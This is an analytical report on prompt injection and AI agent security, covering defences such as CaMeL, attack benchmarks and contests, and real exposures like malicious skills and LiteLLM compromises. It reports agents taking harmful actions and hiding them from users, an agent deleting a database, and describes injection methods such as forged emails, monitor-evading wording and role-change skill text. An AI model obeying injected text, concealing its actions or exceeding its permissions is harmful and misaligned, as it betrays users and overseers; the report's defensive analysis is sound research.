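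An email assistant is also a deputy, because it holds the employee's permissions and reads requests from strangers. Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by making it present the right ticket for each file. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because that repair isn't available for a model, which chooses which permission to use based on the same sequence of tokens that contains the stranger's request.

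Tymshare's user supplied the compiler with a file name, which is data, and never gave it a rogue instruction. So perfectly separating instructions from data would not protect every deputy. For example, an agent told to apply only the fixes that a project's maintainer recommends can apply a harmful one if somebody forges the maintainer's name on a comment, even though the agent is still doing what the user asked.

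### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the same 1975 paper, limits what a confused deputy can do. Injected text can only make an agent do what its permissions allow. According to Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the same injection might do little in an isolated agent with a few narrow tools, but expose data or alter systems if the agent can reach all the user's files and stored passwords. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. Permissions also limit how much damage an agent can do without an attacker, as in the Replit case.

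However, narrow permissions limit the tasks an agent can complete. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which access to more data and more powerful actions lets an agent complete more tasks but increases the damage it can do.

Permissions are also hard to define in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job depends on what the user asks. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", for which the agent needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read. The right permissions therefore have to be worked out for each request, and by the second request the agent may already have read a stranger's text. If a model that has read this text sets the permissions, an attacker can try to influence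 that decision too.

David C suggests that while a model is processing text from some person, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An employee's assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would prevent the theft of private data, but it would also stop the assistant from checking the employee's calendar to answer the stranger.

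### The lethal trifecta in an email assistant

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies one dangerous combination of permissions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The principle of least privilege doesn't specify which permissions are dangerous together.

A company might give an employee an assistant that can read incoming mail, search old mail, and send or delete messages. A stranger emails the assistant, claiming that the employee wants password-reset messages forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. The assistant reads the email and does both, and the deletion removes the evidence. The company could prevent this by removing any one of the trifecta's three parts, but each option has a drawback for the employee.

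The company could remove the untrusted content by letting the assistant process only mail from trusted senders, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. But the assistant then couldn't help with email from new customers, and a trusted colleague could still forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

Removing the private data would mean showing the assistant only the message the employee has open. The model might still obey the stranger, but it would find no password-reset messages to forward. It also could not answer a question about what the employee agreed with a client in March.

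To stop the assistant from sending data out, the company could let it write drafts but not send them, or let it send only to approved addresses. Saltzer and Schroeder call this confinement, meaning that a program may use data but cannot release it. With drafts only, the employee would have to check and send each reply. The company would also have to close less obvious routes, such as the automatic image loading that EchoLeak used, and make sure that no approved service passes data on.

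None of this necessarily stops the last step of the attack. Even a confined assistant could delete the password-reset messages if it had permission to delete mail. The trifecta describes the conditions for theft, but an assistant can destroy data without meeting all of them if it makes a bad decision and has permission to carry it out.

Willison lists earlier demonstrations of such theft, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws involved, usually by closing the route through which data left. Closing that route leaves the other two elements in place, and a tool that can load an image, call an outside service or show a link may provide a new one. This plausibly explains the series of Copilot flaws.

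Vendors have even less control when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent use tools from many publishers through services called MCP servers. One server might read private files while another fetches web pages, and the publishers may not know that a user has combined them.

### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Companies that sell filters for injected text often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

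1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 200 attempts down to 1%, the defender would need to cut the attacker's success rate to about 1 in 20,000 per attempt.

The attempts are often not independent, though. If a model always responds to an email the same way, sending that email 200 times is no better than sending it once. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that one assistant in a hundred always obeys and the rest never do, so repeated attempts on the same assistant would gain nothing. Failed attempts can also change the odds of later ones, lowering them if a defender notices and blocks the sender, or raising them if the attacker learns from the failures.

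Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, which suggests that some cases were much harder than others. A hundred attempts still raised the success rate more than thirteenfold, so a rate measured on single attempts would badly understate the risk from a determined attacker.

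### Blocking attacks outside the model

A system can be safe even if its model can be fooled. Ordinary code can check each action before the agent takes it, and a persuasive email does not change the rules that code applies. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the sales report to the address in Ana's latest email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

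1. A first model, which sees only the employee's request, writes a short program. The program finds Ana's latest email, extracts an address, finds the report and sends it.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. This is data-flow tracking.
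4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an outside email, or require the employee's approval.

If Ana's email contains an instruction to forward password-reset messages, the system won't forward them, because the program is already written and has no such step. The email can still cause the second model to return the wrong address. Whether the system catches that error depends on the labels and the policy.

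CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on its policy. Outside text cannot add actions to the plan, and it can influence the planned actions only as far as the policy allows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but injections got through with them off. In one task, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, which gave the file's author control of the plan.

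Estimates of how much CaMeL impairs an agent's performance vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found a much larger loss in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as an email that determines whether a step runs. Strict mode stopped every forged-data attack but completed only 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. In normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded, which the paper attributes to a bug that dropped some labels.

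These results come from different models and policies, so the gap between 77% and 36.5% doesn't measure the effect of strictness alone. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better plans would not remove the loss that occurs when a policy forbids something the user wanted.

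Narisetty and colleagues describe several problems that remain even if the interpreter works perfectly. CaMeL does not protect a user who reads and believes a misleading summary. Its developers also demonstrated side channels, in which private information leaks through something other than a labelled value, such as whether a program stops with an error. Some tasks require the agent to act on a stranger's text, for example when an employee asks it to add any meeting requests to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve such actions, but people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them.

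Data-flow tracking also offers limited help when there is no attacker. If the first model misunderstands the request and writes a program that deletes the wrong database, every value in the program may come from a trusted source. Only a rule against the deletion, or credentials that don't permit it, would prevent the loss.

### What theory leaves unmeasured

The rate of harm from attacks depends on how often agents read hostile text, how often they follow it, and how often their permissions then allow damage. Theory gives reasons to doubt that training will completely stop agents from following hostile text, and it shows that designers can reduce how often permissions allow damage. This reasoning doesn't establish how many people are planting hostile text or how often harm occurs.

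This explanation also cannot predict how often a particular model will obey. In the forged-data tests, GPT-5.2 without added defences followed 0.2% of a fixed set of injected instructions, but 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded, even though both kinds of attack exploited the same shared sequence of tokens. Researchers have also left many combinations of attack and defence untested. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard meant to address it, of which only 278 had a direct assessment.

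An agent's permissions limit the damage its own mistakes can do, but we can't work out from theory how often that damage will occur. For example, an agent can delete a live database only if its permissions allow it, and we have to observe agents with that permission to learn how often they do.

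## Experiments that attack agents and test defences

Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys injected text by attacking it themselves. They give the agent an ordinary task, put an attacker's instructions in something it will read, and check whether it follows them. Running the same attacks with and without a defence shows how much the defence helps. If prompt injection keeps recurring because defences fail, some attacks in these experiments should succeed even with a defence in place.

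### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a popular test of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency, each with working tools and made-up data. It has 97 user tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting a login code sent to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The office, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases.

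For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise their appointments on a certain day. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns an event with the attacker's text in its description. The agent then writes the summary, and it may also email the login code to the attacker. When it finishes, one function checks whether the user got what they asked for, and another checks whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code for these checks because text that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

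An agent that refused every request would never leak anything, so AgentDojo reports task completion as well as attack success. Even then, a low attack success rate can mean that the agent wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can complete it.

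The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but the variation within them still matters for reading newer figures. On average, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the team chat, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions. When the injected message addressed the user or the model by the wrong name, the success rate fell from 46% to about 23%. An attack success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, message and setting, and changing any one of them can change it a lot.

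Some early defences looked good on this test. A filter that let the agent choose its tools before reading any outside text cut attack success to 7.5%. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that anyone can build a defence that stops a particular set of attacks. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks, but many developers kept using the original ones.

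### What happened when attackers adapted

Kim and colleagues found 60 defence methods in their review of research published up to October 2025, but it is hard to know which of them work against an attacker who is trying to get past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

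Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The other ten addressed prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested eight of those on 80 cases from AgentDojo. In their automated attack, one language model writes several versions of the injected text, the researchers' software tries each on the defended agent, and a second model scores how close it came to succeeding. The first model then uses the scores and the agent's responses to write new versions. The attack can query the agent up to 800 times per case.

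The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed message with this search, for two models that Nasr and colleagues paired with seven of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
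| PromptGuard | Classifier for hostile text | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | Classifier for hostile text | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | Classifier for hostile text | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Classifier for hostile text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the row with no defence, the fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who added a useless filter to that model and ran the standard test would have measured perfect security. The search broke the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

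Some of the gap between the fixed and search figures comes from the number of tries alone, because the fixed message gets one try, while the search counts as successful if any of its versions works. But successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't need many tries, with a median of between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Some defences did reduce the search's success rate. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47%, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that defences of this type add no robustness. However, results vary a lot between runs of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases. PIGuard helped with both models but made the agents much less useful. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

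The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%.

Many of these defences failed against new wording because developers had tuned them on known attacks. Many of the messages that got past the classifiers read like routine office notices and presented the harmful action as a step the user's request required. A classifier strict enough to catch those messages would also block genuine notices, and the classifiers in the table were already blocking many genuine notices. Classifiers have the same problem as the agent's own model, because both must judge the text by reading it.

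The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned, and it raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who knows this can avoid the alarm by writing instructions that apply only when the agent is not summarising. On one open model, a search for attacks that get past MELON succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time when it did.

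Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because those designs would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen cases. Their result therefore applies to defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring hostile text. Their attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email would not have, including access to the classifiers' confidence scores.

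Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and people beat every challenge. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most single submissions still failed. On the task that tested MELON, between 1% and 3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5, with or without the defence. A developer could therefore truthfully report that GPT-5 resisted at least 97% of those attacks, even though people beat every challenge.

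### The public competitions

Larger contests compare models from different companies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, hosted the two largest with support from government institutes and AI developers. The models were commercial or close to release, but the mailboxes, shops and patient records they used were simulated.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. The successes included both indirect prompt injections, which reach an agent through outside content, and direct attacks, in which participants talked to the agent themselves. Some scenarios only required the agent to write something forbidden. Indirect attacks succeeded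 in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. This suggests that the agents were more vulnerable to attacks through outside content, although the comparison was not controlled because participants chose their own methods and targets.

The second contest focused on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and then did not reveal it in its answer to the user. The contest hid the models' names so that participants could not pick targets by reputation.

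Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The agents obeyed more often than these rates suggest, because an attack counted as a success only if the agent's answer also passed the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the test in roughly half of those. Some leaks may be missing from incident catalogues because a victim who reads only the agent's final answer would see nothing wrong.

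Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. If each model had only a few weak points, the rate should have dropped as participants used them up.

General ability explained little of the difference in how often attacks succeeded against each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The first contest had also found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. If they are right, a company cannot count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

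### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

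Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only unusually good attacks get past a resistant model, and good attacks tend to work elsewhere too. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on the next, which would inflate the transfer rates. Whatever the explanation, an attacker can develop a message on one product and use it on another. One template, in which the injected text claims that the agent is inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

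The transfer of attacks between agents helps explain why the same kind of flaw appears in many products. Even if a vendor defends against the attack messages it knows about, researchers can use a technique that worked on another vendor's agent. They need only one success for a publishable demonstration, which may be why catalogues contain so many demonstrated injections even though most attempts fail.

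### Where resistance stands in late 2026

The newest figures come mostly from system cards, the reports that companies publish about their tests of a new model. Anthropic's are the most detailed. The company has changed its tests over time, so the table shows separate measurements rather than one trend.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
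| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026) | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The attack success rate in the first row is nine times the same model's rate in the public contest, because the benchmark used selected strong attacks, while the contest counted every attempt, including weak ones. Rival models did worse on the benchmark, with rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

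The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat reported from the system card, show how much the setting matters. The model never failed in a restricted coding environment, but it failed in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying. A company that relied on the coding result alone would therefore seriously underestimate the risk of letting the model control a desktop. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced its failure rate there after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

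The last two rows are the best evidence of progress because they come from the same test. According to TechFeed, Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes developed the test together, and it contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced a benchmark built from the 2025 contest, and Claude models had come close to the best possible score on that benchmark. Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. For both models, allowing fifteen attempts rather than one raised the success rate about tenfold.

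Some evidence also suggests progress against attackers who adapt. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. For agents that use a web browser, The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios.

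No failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets. Attackers also look for unusual situations, which a sample of typical ones would miss. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The summer figures are recent but not the latest. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and their system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

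### Is injection a shrinking cause?

On one reading of these figures, prompt injection is becoming a minor cause of incidents because models now resist it. On the other, even a small success rate matters when agents read so much text. A rough formula helps to compare them:

successful injections = hostile messages that agents read × chance that each one succeeds

The chance that an injection attempt succeeds on Gray Swan's test fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. If agents read two and a half times as many hostile messages, the number of successful injections would stay the same. At 0.2%, a million hostile messages of the same quality as the test's would still produce 2,000 successes. Dziemian and colleagues support the second reading by noting that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but almost all of these are presumably harmless, and the success rate applies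 only to hostile ones.

The evidence supports the first reading for the best models in the settings their developers test, but not for agents in general. The most and least resistant models in the contest differed seventeenfold, and many companies run cheaper or older models than Opus 5. A fixed collection of 1,130 attacks also has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed, because nobody designed those attacks for Opus 5. Adaptive tests are more convincing, but the published ones cover fewer settings. Even with Opus 5, companies still need limits on permissions, because a 2% success rate after 15 attempts is too high when a sender can easily try many employees.

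Better resistance also cannot explain why catalogues record so few real prompt injections. ROGUE-AI records two, both from a period that began in January 2025. At that time, ten well-chosen attacks could defeat most leading models in nearly every scenario of the first contest. If defences had been the main obstacle, real attackers should have succeeded often that year, because the defences were weak. Either many attacks succeeded and nobody noticed, or few attackers tried.

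### What laboratory rates cannot show about attackers

Contest participants competed for prizes and had to do little of the work a real attacker does. In the second contest they could see the agent's whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause, and got immediate feedback. A criminal has to find out that a company uses an agent, place text where the agent will read it, guess which tools it has, and make money from the result. A wrong guess can make an attack less likely to work, as the AgentDojo messages with the wrong name showed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and do not treat them as estimates of how often real attacks happen. The contest did not test longer attacks, in which the attacker responds to what the agent does.

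Finding a working message seems to be relatively inexpensive. Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the first contest and less than $5 in the second, although these figures leave out the value of participants' time, and most participants won little or nothing. If real attackers are holding back, it is more likely because reaching a victim and profiting from the attack costs too much, or because easier methods such as stolen passwords are available.

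A simulated mailbox also contains nothing worth stealing, so these experiments count an injection as a success once the agent takes the forbidden action. In a real company, another control might stop a transfer, or a stolen document might be worthless. Wang and colleagues found a low rate of harm when they rebuilt reported injection exploits, which is another reason not to treat a laboratory success rate as a rate of damage.

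## Measurements of agents and tools in use

Laboratory attacks show what happens when somebody targets an agent. To find out how many real agents an attacker could reach, researchers scan the internet and the marketplaces where agents get their add-ons. The results help test two explanations: that agents hold too many permissions, and that AI systems fail through ordinary security weaknesses. Most scans measure exposure, meaning weaknesses that somebody could exploit, rather than actual harm. Many also come from firms that sell protection against the weaknesses they report.

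### MCP servers and gateways open to strangers

An MCP server that does not check who is calling will run its tools for anyone who finds its address. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) collected 28,715 possible addresses through search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers by sending them MCP messages. Of these, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant limited access without sharing a password. So at most about 41% had no authentication.

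An open server may do no harm if its tools only return public information. The researchers tested a random sample of the open servers and reported that one gave out real sensitive data.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found authentication deficiencies in 380 of the 414 MCP servers it tested, or 92%. The tested servers came from about 640 active ones it found in July 2026 through eleven sources, such as package registries and internet-wide scanners. The deficient servers include some that only lack OAuth and may still require a key, so 92% is not the share that let anyone call a tool. The sample was also small compared with the more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses in a separate estimate from May.

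The clearest figure on missing authentication concerns LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many companies' models and therefore often stores valuable keys. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. Shriki's employer, Wiz, sells cloud security, but this weakness needs little interpretation. An intruder could at least run AI models at the owner's expense. Wiz also found a flaw that let someone with access to a gateway run code on the machine hosting it.

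Another flaw left the LiteLLM gateway open to SQL injection, because the gateway put the key a caller supplied straight into a database query. Sysdig (2026), another security company, observed the first attempt to exploit the flaw just 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database. An attempt is stronger evidence of danger than a scan result, but it does not show that anyone lost data.

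### Malicious skills

Agents also acquire add-ons called skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job. Anyone can publish one on an open marketplace. Researchers disagree widely about how many are dangerous, partly because they count different things.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code began to support them. An automated analysis reported high-severity findings in 5.2% of them. The true share may have been higher, because the study left out 7,353 skills whose files were already gone, and marketplaces tend to delete malicious ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used a stricter standard and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 of 98,380 skills, about 0.16%, were malicious.

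Scans of ClawHub, a single public registry, found a much higher concentration of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 there, roughly 20% of the registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand in an archived copy, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 from public ClawHub repositories.

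| Study | Where it looked | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | High-severity findings in 5.2% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills from public registries | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | Over 800 malicious (about 20%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Archived copy of ClawHub | 76 confirmed malicious, including copies |
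| *MalSkillBench* | Public ClawHub repositories | 703 malicious |

A few prolific attackers can change these totals. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity to one attacker, and *MalSkillBench* also attributes its collection to a few large campaigns. A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which skills people choose, so it isn't the same as the share of malicious skills in a registry. A registry can contain hundreds of malicious skills that nobody has downloaded.

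The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. But according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, attackers upload many skills at a time and republish the same skill under new names or accounts. One reason incidents recur is that removing a skill doesn't stop its publisher from uploading another.

Most malicious skills use old methods. Of the 703 that *MalSkillBench* examined, 607 offer to do something useful but claim that the user or agent must first install another program, which is the malware. The paper calls the dominant pattern "conventional malware wearing an agent delivery frame". *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted 82 hidden malicious skills by goal and found that most either stole credentials or installed harmful software. The installers ran with the permissions of whoever installed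 the skill, so broad permissions made them more dangerous.

Some skills do depend on the agent following written instructions. Two in *MalSkillBench* include text telling the agent that it is an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", and a helper script rewrites the agent's prompt to make spreading the skill part of its task. Another, described in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, makes the agent send its requests through an attacker's server, exposing details of the user's investments. An antivirus program that looks only for harmful code could miss such an instruction because it is written in ordinary prose.

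### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim already trusts. The March attack on LiteLLM began with a different program, Trivy, which developers use to scan their software for vulnerabilities. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes how it spread:

1. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy's automated build process.
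2. LiteLLM ran Trivy while building its own software, so the altered scanner could read the secrets stored there. They included a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages.
3. The attackers used that token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.
4. The malware searched each machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) also traces the theft to Trivy, which the maintainers believed at the time was the source. It adds that the attackers had bypassed the project's official release process. None of the steps required a language model to make a mistake. Help Net Security instead reports that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw carried out the attack without human direction. Investigators later linked it to TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

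The most familiar summary, that the malicious package was online for about three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, seems to combine two different measurements.

| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk, using PyPI's public data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| Help Net Security | Three hours | Nearly 47,000 |

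*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), published the day after the attack, reports Hnyk's count of downloads, which covers only 46 minutes. PyPI's *LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks, with guidance* (2026) gives a higher count over a longer period. The rates are fairly close, at about 1,000 downloads a minute by Hnyk's count and 800 by PyPI's, so much of the disagreement is about how long the package was available. PyPI's figures are the better guide because PyPI runs the site and recorded when it quarantined the package.

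Neither count measures the number of victims, because companies' build systems download packages automatically, sometimes many times a day, and one company can account for hundreds of downloads. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Others, including the official LiteLLM container image, were safe because they had pinned the package, meaning they had specified an exact version. But 88% of the 2,337 packages that Hnyk found depending on LiteLLM had not pinned it in a way that would have avoided the malicious versions.

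The stolen files are better evidence of harm. InfoStealers reports that Hudson Rock, a threat-intelligence company, obtained an archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 records of build jobs to 2,488 company domains. That is an average of 48 records per domain, so counting affected jobs greatly overstates the number of affected companies. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* also cites an estimate by CloudSEK, another security firm, that 434,000 build pipelines may have been exposed. That figure almost equals the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it may be a count of files rather than separate pipelines.

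Hudson Rock sells access to the stolen data's index, and the companies it names did not confirm its attributions. Even careful attribution is difficult. In one case, an email address pointed to SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. The archive suggests that the malware took real secrets from many organisations, but neither the archive nor the download counts show how many of them then suffered an intrusion or lost money.

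### An agent token with too much power

To test the permissions explanation directly, researchers would list everything each agent's credentials allow, log what its tasks use, and check whether agents with a larger gap between the two cause larger losses. An external scan isn't enough, because it doesn't reveal the credentials behind a server. A second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, shows in one case how wide the gap can be.

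LiteLLM had built an experimental platform on which agents proposed changes to its code. The agents needed permission only to draft changes and submit them for review. The LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the platform instead held a token from the GitHub organisation owner's account, with no added limits. Anyone with the token controlled all the company's code repositories.

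In May somebody accidentally published the platform's master key. Staff removed the file containing it and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The attacker then ran code in LiteLLM's build systems to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release system fetch a malicious package. The review rules blocked it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A token limited to submitting proposals would not have allowed this. It might not have stopped the whole attack, though, because permission to write even a draft change can be enough to run code in a build system and steal the secrets there.

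Narrower permissions would therefore have helped here, even though no agent had misbehaved. The platform was dangerous because of the token it stored, and any other automation tool with that token would have been dangerous too. One case cannot show how many companies give agents this much access.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release. Within about four and a half hours of the release's upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the attack.

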